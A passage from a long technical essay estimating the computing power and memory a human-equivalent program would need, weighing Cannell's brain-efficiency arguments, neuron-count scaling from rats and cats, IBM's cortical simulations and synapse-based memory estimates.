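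Cannell explains the brain's slowness in the same way. Neurons fire at most about 1,000 times a second, a million times slower than a chip's clock. Running the same circuit at a million steps a second would take about 10 kilowatts. Because neurons are slow, the brain has time for only a dozen to a hundred steps when it recognises something, so Cannell infers that its circuits use close to the fewest steps possible. He also thinks the resemblance between trained image networks and the visual cortex suggests that engineers and evolution are converging on the same good design.

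In *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell’s Brain Efficiency*, a discussion thread that offered money for technical reviews of his claims, Cannell extended the argument from hardware to software. He wrote that the process that optimised the brain's hardware also optimised its wiring and learning algorithms, over the same period. Energy use supports this argument, because every unnecessary synaptic event uses energy from food. An animal that could think equally well with a hundredth of the events would have had a large advantage, so hundreds of millions of years of selection should have removed waste on that scale.

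Some evidence suggests that evolution tuned circuits for energy efficiency. In *Communication consumes 35 times more energy than computation in the human cortex*, Levy and Calvert (2021) calculated how many inputs would give a cortical neuron the most information per joule. The best value, counting only inputs that transmit successfully, was about 2,000, close to the number they derived from data. This supports Cannell's view of how well evolution adjusted the number of synapses, but it does not compare the cortex with a different way of doing the same job.

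### The sparsity objection

Cannell accepted Byrnes's count of 10^14 synaptic events a second but replied that an RTX 4090 could not process them at anything like its peak speed. Most pairs of neurons have no connection, and most neurons are silent at any moment. A graphics processor reaches its top speed only on dense matrices, which are tables of numbers in which it processes every entry, including the zeros. Cannell converted the brain's activity into dense arithmetic as follows:

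- Synapses: 10^14
- Entries in the dense table, at least ten times as many: 10^15, mostly zeros
- Updates: 100 per second
- Total: 10^17 FLOP/s

Compared with a baseline of one event per synapse per second, missing connections raise the required computation tenfold and silent neurons raise it a hundredfold. The total of 10^17 FLOP/s would require 100 to 1,000 RTX 4090 cards at the 10^14 to 10^15 FLOP/s that Cannell assumes for each.

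Fetching data is a separate problem. Multiplying a table of N × N numbers by a single list of N signals takes about 2N² arithmetic steps and uses each number from the table once. A program that processes N lists together can use each number N times. Cannell wrote in the prize thread that graphics processors perform about 1,000 low-precision operations in the time they take to fetch one value from memory. A single brain-like program has only one list of signals at each moment, so it would leave the arithmetic units idle most of the time.

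His numbers of processors answer different questions:

| Processors | What Cannell says they provide |
|---|---|
| 1 | Enough arithmetic to run a brain-sized circuit at the brain's speed |
| 100 RTX 4090s | Enough memory bandwidth for one copy, at 10^14 bytes a second |
| About 1,000 | Enough memory to hold the circuit, and enough arithmetic to run about 1,000 copies together |

The figures of one processor and 1,000 processors come from *Brain Efficiency*, and neither takes the zeros into account. A thousand copies at 10^17 FLOP/s each would need 10^20 FLOP/s, a hundred times what 1,000 cards could supply at 10^15 each. The figure of 100 cards does not depend on the zeros, because it counts one byte for each synaptic event. With the RTX 5090's higher bandwidth, it falls to 56 cards.

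All these figures assume that the program copies the brain's network. Byrnes replied that the best way to do the cortex's job on a chip is unlikely to involve a virtual counterpart for each neuron. Cannell's own comparison with GPT-3 supports Byrnes's view. Cannell estimated that two passes through GPT-3 take about 8 × 10^11 operations, and that the brain's language areas perform between 3 × 10^11 and 3 × 10^12 in 0.3 seconds. He thinks the two do much the same computation, so his figures imply that a dense network can do it without the thousandfold penalty. He thinks the advantage of the brain's larger and sparser network is in learning, since the brain needs perhaps a hundredth as much training data.

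A compact network also needs less bandwidth. If an RTX 5090 had enough memory to hold GPT-3's 175 billion parameters at one byte each, it could read them all in a tenth of a second, fast enough to produce about ten word fragments a second. The sparsity objection is therefore strong against running the brain's wiring diagram on a PC, but much weaker against running a program that replaces that diagram.

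### What the energy pays for

Of the brain's often-quoted 20 watts, Levy and Calvert's audit assigns only 0.1 watts to computation, narrowly defined, in the cortex and 3.5 watts to long-distance communication. Balasubramanian (2021), in *Brain power*, explains that communication moves information without transforming it, as the optic nerve does between the eye and the brain, while computation turns inputs into a different output. The split depends on the accounting. A year earlier, Levy and Calvert (2020), in *Computation in the human cerebral cortex uses less than 0.2 watts*, had put computation at 0.2 watts and communication at over 20 times as much.

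Merkle's calculation measures how far impulses can travel, so it is mainly a limit on communication rather than computation. A program that moved data less could do the same computing within a smaller budget. Computers don't obviously have an advantage here, though. *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* cites figures of about 20 femtojoules for adding two 32-bit numbers and 1.3 nanojoules for fetching them from memory, roughly 64,000 times as much energy.

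Levy and Calvert also find that a neuron's computation uses 10^8 times the physical minimum energy per bit, which seems to contradict Cannell. Their figure of 0.1 watts is at the bottom of his range for synapses, so they disagree mainly about what that energy accomplishes. Meier's 10^-14 joules per synaptic event is about three million times Landauer's minimum for one bit, but only about six times Cannell's minimum for an 8-bit analogue multiplication. The abstract of a 2025 physics talk, *Overcoming thermal fluctuations requires large energetic costs for biological computation*, offers Cannell some support. It estimates that transmission between neurons uses at least a million times the energy set by the basic bound, and argues that the need to overcome noise can explain this.

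Yudkowsky did not find Cannell's conclusion credible. In the prize thread he again pointed to the thousands of ions that cells must pump back for each signal, and added that synapses must take back some 10,000 transmitter molecules. Cannell answered that a synapse also stores and updates its strength, and that a minimal circuit for all this would need around 100,000 elements. Another participant objected that Cannell had calculated how much computation it takes to model a synapse, which may be far more than the synapse contributes to thought. If Cannell is right about precision, the brain uses energy efficiently for each event, but that does not show that thinking needs all 10^14 events.

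Cannell's model of wires did worse. *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* reproduces Byrnes's argument that moving a bit along a short wire need not erase anything, because the voltage rises along the whole wire at once and there is no row of separate bits to overwrite. Another prizewinner calculated that a 100-metre coaxial cable could lose only about 0.05 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, 200 times less than the bottom of Cannell's range. Such a cable is far too thick for a chip or a brain, so the example refutes the claim that the range is a law of physics, but not that it is a practical limit for thin wires. The contest's organiser, who had once given a talk on Cannell's perspective, became much more sceptical of it and judged the wire model probably invalid.

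Even a large gap in energy efficiency would matter little to someone with a PC, because electricity is cheap, as Byrnes calculated. *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence* argues that a superintelligence on present-day chips would need more energy than civilisation can supply. Its figures for the supercomputer Frontier, 21 megawatts for 1.685 × 10^18 FLOP/s, imply about 12 kilowatts for 10^15 FLOP/s, or $1.25 an hour at ten cents a kilowatt-hour. A household socket cannot supply 12 kilowatts, but $1.25 an hour is cheap for labour. Cannell calculated that the world's entire power output, which he put at under 5 terawatts, could run 250 million machines at 20 kilowatts each. Energy could therefore limit how many human-level programs run at once, but it would not prevent someone from running one.

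### From energy to algorithms

A machine can be very energy-efficient while running a program that uses far more operations than necessary. Cannell accepts this. A footnote to *Brain Efficiency* excludes the efficiency of learned methods, such as those people use to discover theories in physics. When a commenter suggested that many of the brain's neurons might be removable, as they are in artificial networks, Cannell replied that this is also true of a student's first network on a graphics processor. He called it a matter of software, separate from the efficiency of the hardware. His physical argument therefore doesn't determine the savings factor, and the case against a large one depends on evolution.

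Evolution could select only algorithms that neurons can run. Neurons are slow, so the brain has to do a great deal in parallel, and an algorithm that takes the fewest steps often uses more operations in total. For example, a machine can find a name in an alphabetical list of a million by comparing it with every entry at once, which takes one step and a million comparisons. It can also repeatedly halve the list, which takes 20 steps and 20 comparisons. A chip running at a billion cycles a second has time for the extra steps, since it completes 100 million in the tenth of a second that the brain needs for perhaps ten. The brain could therefore use few steps, as Cannell's evidence indicates, and still use many more operations than a chip would need. Nobody knows how much of human thought could be done in more steps with fewer operations.

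Selection for saving energy may also have been weak for deliberate thought. Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take to Think* (2025) describes a review led by the neuroscientist Sharna Jamadar, which found that a brain working on a task uses only 5% more energy than a brain at rest. That is about one watt, so halving the extra energy would save half a watt. The energy used at rest may support a lot of useful processing, and Jamadar (2025) describes the brain as organised to get the most computation from the least energy. But the small increase during tasks makes it harder to argue that food scarcity made human reasoning efficient.

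Two people whose brains have about the same mass and power supply can differ enormously in what they can do. Cannell concedes that the brain is probably inefficient at multiplying large numbers, but he mentions von Neumann as a possible exception. If von Neumann's neurons used about as much energy as anyone else's, his advantage came from how his brain was organised or what it had learned. Energy use and synapse count therefore do not determine how well a brain performs a task, so matching an average person's performance might take less computing power than an average brain has.

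This argument can't be used to estimate the savings factor, because being able to solve a problem that someone else can't doesn't mean solving it with a hundredth of the operations. All human brains also share the same basic learning system. If most of the brain's computation goes into running that system, learned tricks would save only a small part of the total, and a large saving would require a better system than any person has.

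### When a hundredfold saving would be impossible

If the starting estimate is 10^14 operations a second, a savings factor of 100 is impossible only when every program that matches people needs more than 10^12. This would be true if even one essential ability needed more than that in any program. Carlsmith's middle guess for classifying images as well as a person does was exactly 10^12 FLOP/s, but it included a hundredfold allowance for which he had little evidence.

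To establish such a minimum from the brain, someone would have to show that the ability uses more than 1% of the brain's synaptic events and that few of those events are redundant. Meister thinks the brain uses huge numbers of neurons to represent one variable, which suggests that many are redundant. There would also have to be no other algorithm that does the job with far fewer operations, including algorithms that neurons are too slow or too noisy to run. Christiano expects the brain's methods to be close to the best possible for some tasks. That would meet this condition if it were true of an essential task, but it is untested.

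Starting from Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP/s makes the requirement stricter, because the minimum would then have to exceed 10^13 FLOP/s. His figure also allows about ten FLOP per synaptic event, so if one is enough, the first tenfold saving requires no better algorithm.

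## From rat and cat brains to the human brain

If computing power is proportional to brain mass, programmers could test the hardware estimates on a rat long before they could match a person. Moravec's figure of 1,000 MIPS for 0.02 grams of retinal circuitry comes to 5 × 10^10 instructions per second for each gram of tissue. Multiplying by the mass of a whole brain gives:

- Rat: 2 grams × 5 × 10^10 = 10^11 instructions per second
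- Cat: 30 grams × 5 × 10^10 = 1.5 × 10^12
- Human: 1,500 grams × 5 × 10^10 = 7.5 × 10^13

In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, Moravec (2000) made the same calculation for a gram of rat brain and got 50,000 MIPS. He called the method a "risky extrapolation" that would have to serve until someone found a better one.

A savings factor reduces all three figures in the same proportion:

| Savings factor | Rat | Cat | Human |
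|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10^11 | 1.5 × 10^12 | 7.5 × 10^13 |
| 10 | 10^10 | 1.5 × 10^11 | 7.5 × 10^12 |
| 100 | 10^9 | 1.5 × 10^10 | 7.5 × 10^11 |

A top-end PC of 2007, at 10^11 operations per second, could run a rat-level program with no saving. It would need a savings factor of 15 for a cat-level program and 750 for a human-level one. A 1995 home computer would be about 33 times too slow for a rat-level program even with a savings factor of 100. The RTX 5090 at its 32-bit peak is fast enough for every entry in the table. When memory bandwidth limits it to 1.8 × 10^12 operations per second, it is still just fast enough for a cat-level program with no saving, but a human-level program would need a savings factor of about 40.

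By this estimate, PCs have been fast enough to match a rat for nearly twenty years, yet nobody has written a program that does everything a rat does. This is only weak evidence against the estimate, because few programmers have tried. Moravec compared robots with simpler animals, rating those with 10 MIPS as equal to insects or the tiniest fish. He noted that a shifted bar code could confuse these robots, much as a streetlight traps a moth. He considered 1,000 MIPS guppy-like, and at that speed his own robots could build detailed three-dimensional maps of a room. He based these comparisons on impressions of behaviour and didn't measure what the animals could do.

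He also expected robots with 5,000 MIPS, comparable to a lizard's brain, to handle almost any simple chore by about 2010. A cheap laptop had twice that speed by 2008, but the robots didn't appear. Either the programs were harder to write than he thought or 5,000 MIPS was too little.

### Scaling by neurons and synapses

Researchers at IBM needed counts of neurons and synapses when they simulated networks as large as animal brains. Ananthanarayanan, Esser and colleagues (2009), in *The Cat is Out of the Bag*, used figures for the cortex alone, which give different ratios from brain mass:

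| Measure | Rat | Cat | Human | Human ÷ rat | Human ÷ cat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain mass | 2 g | 30 g | 1,500 g | 750 | 50 |
| Cortical neurons | 55 million | 763 million | 20 billion | 364 | 26 |
| Cortical synapses | 0.44 trillion | 6.1 trillion | 200 trillion | 455 | 33 |

Scaling up from 10^11 instructions per second for the rat gives a human estimate of 3.6 × 10^13 by neuron count and 4.5 × 10^13 by synapse count. Scaling up from the cat gives 3.9 × 10^13 and 4.9 × 10^13. All four are between half and two-thirds of the estimate by brain mass, a small difference for estimates this rough.

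The synapse counts add little independent evidence because they are essentially the neuron counts multiplied by a constant. Dividing synapses by neurons gives 8,000 synapses per neuron in both the rat and the cat, and a round 10,000 in people.

Human neurons may differ from a rat's by more than that. Lennie (2003), in *The Cost of Cortical Computation*, estimated that the average human cortical neuron has 17,500 synapses and fibres 2.5 times as long as a rodent's. With 17,500 synapses on each of 20 billion neurons, the human cortex would have about 800 times as many synapses as IBM's rat-scale simulation, slightly more than the ratio by mass.

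Energy use gives a lower ratio. Lennie found that an impulse in human cortex uses 3.3 times as much energy as one in rat cortex, while human cortex burns glucose at a third of the rat's rate. He concluded that far fewer neurons are active in people. If the one-third rate holds for the whole brain and computing is proportional to energy use, a human brain computes as much as about 250 rat brains, which makes the estimate 2.5 × 10^13. The choice of measure changes the rat-to-human ratio by a factor of about three. When Carlsmith scaled up from the retina, the same choice changed the result by a factor of a thousand.

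### Neuron counts in rodents and primates

Part of the difference between mass and neuron count comes from a pattern that the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel discovered. Her method turns brain tissue into a liquid, using a detergent that dissolves the cells but leaves their nuclei intact. Researchers shake the liquid to spread the nuclei evenly, count those in a few drops under a microscope, and use a stain to find what fraction came from neurons. This is much faster than counting cells in thin slices, so her group and others could compare dozens of species.

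Larger rodent brains have more neurons, and those neurons are larger on average, so brain mass grows faster than neuron number. *Cellular scaling rules for the brain of afrotherians* reports that brain mass in rodents and rabbits scales with neuron number to the power of 1.5, so a brain with ten times as many neurons weighs about 32 times as much. Elephant shrews and other afrotherians, a group that includes the elephants, follow nearly the same rule. *Cellular scaling rules for the brain of Artiodactyla* reports an exponent of 1.37 for hoofed mammals such as pigs and antelopes. In primates, brain mass grows roughly in proportion to neuron number. *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity* describes the human brain as a linearly scaled-up primate brain, and *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* reports that it weighs about as much as expected for a primate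 with its number of neurons.

Those exponents relate mass to neurons. The scaling exponent in the formula for computing power goes the other way, from mass to computation, so it is the reciprocal if every neuron does the same amount of computing:

| Group | Mass grows as neurons to the power | Implied scaling exponent | Increase in neurons when mass rises 750-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rodents and rabbits | 1.50 | 0.67 | 83 |
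| Afrotherians | 1.45 | 0.69 | 96 |
| Hoofed mammals | 1.37 | 0.73 | 124 |
| Insectivores | 1.02 | 0.98 | 676 |
| Primates | about 1 | about 1 | about 750 |

A rat whose brain grew to 1,500 grams under the rodent rule would have 83 times its original number of neurons. Scaling by that number gives 8.3 × 10^12 instructions per second, a ninth of the result from scaling by mass. But this estimate is for a rat with a larger brain, not for a person. Rodent and primate brains follow different rules, so neither exponent describes the step from rat to human. IBM's cortical figures correspond to an exponent of 0.89 and Lennie's energy figures to 0.83. A monkey would be a better starting point, since its brain follows the same rule as ours, but nobody has a program that does a monkey brain's work either.

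The assumption that every neuron does the same amount of computing is also questionable. Larger rodents have bigger neurons, and Moravec expected bigger neurons to do more computing. If he is right, computing could grow in proportion to mass even in rodents, and the lower exponents would reflect the size of neurons rather than how much computing a brain does.

### A direct count of the cat's neurons

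IBM's figure of 763 million neurons in the cat's cortex was probably about three times too high. *Dogs Have the Most Neurons, Though Not the Largest Brain* (Jardim-Messeder et al., 2017) used Herculano-Houzel's method and reported 250 million, based on counting one side of one cat's brain and doubling the result. Cats vary, but the paper puts the error in counting any one brain at under 10%, so a threefold difference is hard to explain by chance.

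After the correction, the human-to-cat ratio is larger for neurons than for mass, whereas IBM's figures had made it smaller. That cat's brain weighed 34.9 grams, a forty-third of a 1,500-gram human brain. *The uniqueness of the human brain*, a 2024 review, puts the human cortex at 16 billion neurons, 64 times as many as the cat's. For the whole brain, the neuron ratio is 71.

This cat's brain is equivalent to 1.7 × 10^12 instructions per second at the retina's rate per gram, and multiplying by 64 gives 1.1 × 10^14 for a person. That is close to Moravec's rounded figure of 10^14. It is also nearly three times the result from IBM's count, although the two calculations start from the same retina and species. Counts of human cortical neurons are also uncertain. The review lists three studies with averages of 10.2, 16.5 and 21 billion, and in each study some individuals had about twice as many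 as others.

### Animals that do not fit the mass rule

Jardim-Messeder and colleagues also examined seven other carnivores, and in some of these species mass poorly predicts the number of neurons in the cortex. Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014) counted the African elephant's neurons in *The elephant brain in numbers*.

| Animal | Brain mass | Instructions per second at the retina's rate | Neurons in the cortex |
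|---|---|---|---|
| Raccoon | 34 g | 1.7 × 10^12 | 438 million |
| Cat | 35 g | 1.7 × 10^12 | 250 million |
| Dog | 86 g | 4.3 × 10^12 | 528 million |
| Lion | 199 g | 10^13 | 545 million |
| Brown bear | 315 g | 1.6 × 10^13 | 251 million |
| Human | 1,500 g | 7.5 × 10^13 | 16 billion |
| African elephant | about 4,500 g | 2.3 × 10^14 | 5.6 billion |

The bear's brain is nine times as heavy as the cat's, but its cortex has the same number of neurons. A gram of raccoon cortex has 16 times as many neurons as a gram of bear cortex. Jardim-Messeder and colleagues suggest that large carnivores can't get enough food to support both a big body and a cortex with many neurons.

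The bear looks less odd if the cerebellum is included. Its whole brain has 9.6 billion neurons, nearly eight times the cat's total, and almost all of the extra neurons are in the cerebellum. The elephant's neurons are also concentrated there. It has 257 billion, three times as many as a person, with 97.5% in the cerebellum. If Byrnes is right that a chip would not need a cerebellum, the cortex is the better guide. *Genetic Mechanisms Underlying Cortical Evolution in Mammals* notes that the elephant's cortex has twice the volume of ours but a third as many neurons.

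If computing scaled with brain mass, matching an elephant's brain would take three times as much computing as matching a person's. Elephants have excellent long-term memories, but they are worse than chimpanzees at using tools and, as far as anyone knows, can't do science. A sperm whale's brain, at about 8 kilograms, would need more than five times as much computing as ours. These animals' brains may do that much computing but use it for large bodies, hearing or fine control of a trunk. If so, mass could still be a fair guide to how much a brain computes, even if it doesn't show how well the animal thinks. Neuron counts have a similar problem, since a long-finned pilot whale has about twice as many neurons in its cortex as a person.

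Birds break the rule in the opposite direction. Olkowicz and colleagues reported in 2016 that a raven's 14-gram brain has about 2.2 billion neurons and a macaw's 21-gram brain about 3.1 billion. A cat's 35-gram brain has 1.2 billion. Ravens and their relatives in the crow family solve problems that cats do not, including some that require tools. Yet at the retina's rate per gram, a raven needs 7 × 10^11 instructions per second, less than half the cat's figure. Either a gram of raven brain does more computing than a gram of cat brain, or ravens get better results from fewer operations. The second possibility would be a savings factor produced by evolution, but we can't tell which is true from the behaviour of the two animals.

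### IBM's simulations

Building a network with as many neurons as an animal's brain measures the computing it takes, without relying on the retina. Between 2006 and 2009, Dharmendra Modha's group at IBM did this with a program called C2. As Modha (2007), in *FAQs and Summary*, explains, it updated each neuron at every time step but worked on a synapse only when the neuron on either side fired. Modha (2009), in *Archives for 2009*, lists the main runs:

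| Date | Scale | Processors | Memory | Neurons | Synapses | Times slower than life |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2006 | 40% of a mouse's cortex | 4,096 | 1 TB | 8 million | 50 billion | 10 |
| April 2007 | Rat's cortex | 32,768 | 8 TB | 56 million | 448 billion | 10 |
| March 2009 | 1% of a human cortex | 32,768 | 32 TB | 200 million | 2 trillion | 100–1,000 |
| November 2009 | Cat's cortex | 147,456 | 144 TB | 1.6 billion | 8.6 trillion | 100–1,000 |

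By the later direct count, the cat-scale network had more than six times as many neurons as a cat's cortex.

The rat simulation took nine seconds to run one second of activity, at an average of one impulse per neuron, on a machine with a peak of 92 teraflops. Running it in real time would therefore take about 8 × 10^14 FLOP/s, roughly 8,000 times the retina-based estimate for a rat. Modha puts the speed of the cat machine at 0.5 petaflops, or 5 × 10^14 FLOP/s, and the best speed of the simulation at 1/83 of real time. Running that simulation in real time would therefore take 4 × 10^16 FLOP/s, nearly 28,000 times the retina-based estimate for a cat.

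These are peak speeds, so the machines performed fewer useful operations per second than the totals given. In the rat simulation, the machine could have carried out about 1,900 operations for each impulse that reached a synapse, while Carlsmith allows 1 to 100. Moving messages between processors and waiting for memory probably used up much of the difference.

Modha's forecast for a human-scale simulation rose sharply in two years. In 2007 he multiplied the rat machine by 400, the ratio of neurons, and got 36.8 petaflops and 3.2 petabytes of memory. But the rat run was nine times slower than real time, and a machine 400 times larger would have been too. By 2009 he expected a real-time run to need over an exaflop, or 10^18 FLOP/s, and 4 petabytes. The cat run leads to nearly the same number, since it covered about 4.5% of a human cortex:

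5 × 10^14 FLOP/s × 83 ÷ 0.045 = 9 × 10^17 FLOP/s

The 2009 program also used time steps a tenth as long and a more detailed model of synapses, which helps explain the higher figure. Vu (2009), in *First Full-Scale Simulation of Cat-Size Cortex is a Gordon Bell Prize Winner*, noted that an exaflop was 1,000 times the speed of the fastest supercomputers at the time. Modha thought an exaflop machine might exist in 2019. Frontier became the first supercomputer to pass an exaflop on the standard benchmark in 2022.

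Another IBM forecast counted processors. Fischetti (2011), in *IBM Simulates 4.5 percent of the Human Brain*, reports that IBM needed 512 processors to simulate a mouse brain, 2,048 for a rat and 24,576 for a cat, and expected to need 880,000 for a person. Each processor had a gigabyte of memory, which works out to between four and five bytes per synapse in all four cases. IBM was scaling by the number of synapses, so its human forecast followed directly from the human synapse count.

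C2 did the same work for every synapse by design, so a network twice as large had to use about twice as much computing. This would be true whether or not an animal with twice as many synapses needs twice the computing to behave as it does, so the simulations don't show that thinking requires computing in proportion to brain size.

### What the model neurons left out

Each of Modha's simulated neurons was a single point with no branches. It added up its inputs, fired, and slowed its firing when it had been active for a while. The synapses were more detailed, with four kinds of channel and strengths that changed with activity. The wiring followed statistics from studies of cat cortex rather than any real animal's connections, and did not yet include the long-range links between specialised areas such as those for vision and movement.

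Henry Markram considered this far too simple. He was building a more detailed simulation in Switzerland, called Blue Brain, which divided each neuron into hundreds of electrical compartments. In a letter to IBM's chief technology officer on 23 November 2009, quoted in eWeek's *Rival Scientist Calls IBM Cat Brain Simulation a Scam*, he called the network "not even close to an ant's brain in complexity". According to The Kurzweil Library's *IBM Cat Brain Simulation Dismissed as ‘Hoax’ by Rival Scientist* (2009), he said point neurons leave out 99.999% of the brain, including the branches and the detailed ion channels.

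IBM had claimed less than Markram suggested. IEEE Spectrum's *The Cat Brain Cliff Notes* (2009) describes Modha repeatedly correcting journalists who called IBM's simulation a cat brain, when he claimed only that it was on the scale of one. He had said the same about the rat simulation in 2007. He said that the simulated rat "does not sniff cheese" and the simulated cat does not chase the rat. The network did reproduce some activity that neuroscientists see in living cortex, such as the way a stimulus spreads through groups of neurons and the slow alternation between active and quiet periods. In a demonstration that used the IBM logo as the stimulus, Modha pointed out that the network was only passing the pattern along, not learning it.

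That is why the runs are not evidence of cat-level behaviour. The network had no body and no task, and it had never learned to do anything. If someone had scrambled its connections while keeping the same statistics, no test of ability would have detected the change. A cat's abilities depend on which neurons connect to which, and the simulation reproduced only the number of connections.

More realistic neurons wouldn't have solved this. The neuroscientist Sebastian Seung objects in *Another Perspective on Massive Brain Simulations*, a book excerpt in Scientific American, that Blue Brain also lacked a clear criterion of success. Its neurons were better than IBM's, but its wiring was random too, because nobody had mapped the connections of any cortex. Seung thought Markram's attack on IBM's project also cast doubt on Markram's own Blue Brain.

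Later work on the fruit fly supports Seung's emphasis on wiring. In 2009, IEEE Spectrum gave a fly's reaction to a drink of sugar water as an example of something no one could simulate. In 2024, Shiu and colleagues built a model of the fly's whole brain, with more than 125,000 neurons, from a map of its connections. When they activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, it correctly predicted which other neurons respond to the taste and help start feeding. Each neuron in the model was a simple point, as in IBM's program. For this behaviour, the right wiring mattered more than detailed cells, but this doesn't show that points are good enough for a cat, whose neurons have more elaborate branches.

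### Larger and more detailed runs since 2009

IBM's next system had as many synapses as a human brain. Modha (2012) and his colleagues ran a network of 530 billion neurons and 137 trillion synapses on the Sequoia supercomputer, about 1,500 times slower than real time. DARPA, the American defence research agency that funded the work, set the target of 10^14 synapses. Modha cites textbook estimates of 0.6 × 10^14 and 2.4 × 10^14 for a human brain. The network simulated the design of a new kind of chip, and Modha stated that it was not a biologically realistic simulation of the human brain.

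In 2024, Lu and colleagues simulated 86 billion neurons, about as many as the human brain has, on 14,012 graphics processors. They arranged the network using brain scans, and it reproduced some of the slow changes in blood oxygen that scanners record in people at rest. But it had only 47.8 trillion synapses, or fewer than 600 per neuron, well below the usual estimates for people.

In 2025, researchers in Japan and at the Allen Institute in Seattle used the supercomputer Fugaku to run the largest detailed simulation of a mouse's cortex. It had about 9 million neurons with branches and ion channels, joined by 26 billion synapses. IBM had simulated nearly as many neurons, and almost twice as many synapses, in 2006. Fugaku is tens of thousands of times as fast as the machine IBM used, so most of the extra power went into detail. A researcher who thinks that branches and channels matter will therefore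 estimate that matching a mouse's brain takes far more computing power than one who doesn't. The simulations can't show who is right until one of the networks does something a mouse can do.

### Cannell's ranking by training computation

Cannell has proposed comparing species by how much computation they have performed while growing up, instead of by how fast their brains run. He multiplies the operations a brain performs each second by the number of seconds until the animal matures, and compares the result with the total computation used to train an artificial network. In his view, this product predicts intelligence better than any other measure as simple. His figure for the cat uses the whole-brain count from Jardim-Messeder and colleagues:

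1.2 × 10^9 neurons × 1,000 synapses each × 100 operations per second × 2 × 10^7 seconds = 2.4 × 10^21 operations

| Brain or program | Training computation | Abilities, as Cannell lists them |
|---|---|---|
| Honeybee | 10^17 | General robot |
| Lizard | 10^19 | General robot |
| AlphaGo | 5 × 10^20 | Professional-level Go |
| Cat | 2 × 10^21 | Ambush, play, curiosity |
| Raven | 2 × 10^22 | Tools, plans, self-recognition |
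| VPT, a network that plays Minecraft | 5 × 10^22 | Minecraft |
| GPT-3 | 3 × 10^23 | Many language tasks |
| Human | 10^25 | General intelligence |

The ranking accounts for the raven better than brain mass does. Cannell's raven has nearly twice as many neurons as his cat and takes five times as long to mature, so it gets about ten times the training. He uses the same idea to explain the pilot whale, which matures sooner than people do and also has less to learn from in the open ocean. This second explanation weakens the claim that a single number is enough. He also ranked the animals' intelligence by his own judgement, and someone else might have ordered some of them differently.

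Comparisons between brains and programs depend heavily on his figure of 100 operations per second at each synapse. That is about a hundred times the average firing rate, because it includes his allowance for silent neurons. Counting only actual impulses would cut every animal's total a hundredfold without changing their order. The human figure would fall to about 10^23, below GPT-3's, although a person could do many things that GPT-3 could not.

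About 78% of the neurons Cannell counted in the cat are in the cerebellum, where most cells have only a handful of synapses each. He makes this point himself when he explains why elephants are not cleverer than people, but he still gives every neuron in the cat 1,000 synapses. The error may be small, since 250 million cortical neurons with IBM's 8,000 synapses each would have 2 trillion synapses, compared with his 1.2 trillion.

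Training computation is also a poor guide to the speed a finished program needs. A raven that takes five times as long to grow up doesn't need a brain five times as fast. We can roughly estimate running compute for one program in the ranking, VPT, which OpenAI trained on recordings of people playing Minecraft. Cannell places it between a cat and a raven in intelligence. His figures imply about 3 × 10^11 operations per image in training, and running a network takes about a third as much computation per image as training it. At 20 images a second, VPT would need about 2 × 10^12 FLOP/s, close to the retina-based estimate of 1.5 × 10^12 for a cat.

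The agreement is not impressive, because VPT cannot do what a cat does. It plays one game, using images of 128 × 128 pixels, and it learned from human demonstrations. Cannell thought a similar program might learn to behave like a cat in a realistic simulation, perhaps with ten times as much training, but he had no such program to measure.

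## How much memory a human-equivalent program needs

A human-equivalent program needs a computer that can store what a person knows and retrieve it in time to use it, as well as one that can calculate fast enough. A commenter on Byrnes's essay *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* estimated the hardware needed to run a brain of 68 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each. The arithmetic would take 17 data-centre graphics processors, but storing the connections at one byte each would take 68 terabytes, the memory of about 850 such processors with 80 gigabytes each. If this is the right way to count, no ordinary PC has enough memory, however fast it is. Estimates based on tests of what people remember are hundreds of thousands of times smaller.

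### Counting synapses

The simplest estimate gives each synapse one byte to record its strength:

10^14 synapses × 1 byte = 10^14 bytes, or 100 terabytes

*Artificial Stupidity* assumes only one bit per synapse, or 12.5 terabytes in total. It also cites the mathematician Alan Turing's limits of 10^10 and 10^15 bits, or 1.25 gigabytes and 125 terabytes. The highest figure is John von Neumann's 10^20 bits. Merkle (1988) explains in *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?* that von Neumann counted every nerve impulse in a lifetime, which is almost certainly far more than the brain keeps.

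Neuroscientists have since measured how finely the brain sets a synapse's strength. Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015), in *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*, used electron microscope images to reconstruct a tiny block of rat hippocampus, a region that helps form new memories. They looked for pairs of synapses connecting the same nerve fibre to the same dendrite. Both synapses in a pair have had the same history of signals, so any difference in size shows how imprecisely the brain sets it. Sizes typically varied by about 8% within a pair, but ranged over a factor of 60 across the tissue. That leaves room for about 26 distinguishable sizes, and since size tracks strength, a synapse could store log2(26) = 4.7 bits. The measure of imprecision comes from only 17 pairs, from three animals.

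*Information encoded in volumes and areas of dendritic spines is nearly maximal* uses a different method on several mammals and gets 1.9 to 3.4 bits per synapse. For 10^14 synapses, the two studies imply between 24 and 59 terabytes, so one byte per synapse is a reasonable round number for the strengths, but it leaves out the wiring. *On human nanoscale synaptome* calculates that identifying one of 86 billion neurons takes five bytes. Storing both each synapse's strength and where it leads would therefore take about 600 terabytes.

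All these figures describe the information someone could read by examining the synapses under a microscope. *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity and Can Explain Graded Amnesia* treats that as an upper bound, because the brain can use only the information it can retrieve through the firing of its own neurons. In the theoretical model of *Optimal Learning Rules for Discrete Synapses*, the information stored per synapse falls when the number of synapses is large. Adding up synapses can also overcount the information in pairs like those Bartol and colleagues found, because if two synapses match due to a shared history, the second stores almost nothing new.

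### Measuring what people remember

In *How Much Do People Remember?* (1986), the psychologist Thomas Landauer (not the physicist behind Landauer's principle) analysed memory experiments instead of counting synapses. People in these experiments read text, looked at pictures, or listened to words, nonsense syllables and short passages of music. According to Merkle, the experimenters tested them minutes to days later, often with true-or-false or multiple-choice questions, which even a vague memory can help answer. In many of the experiments, a second group took the same test without having seen the material. The difference between the groups' scores showed how much people had remembered rather than guessed. Landauer expressed that amount in bits and divided it by the time people had spent memorising.

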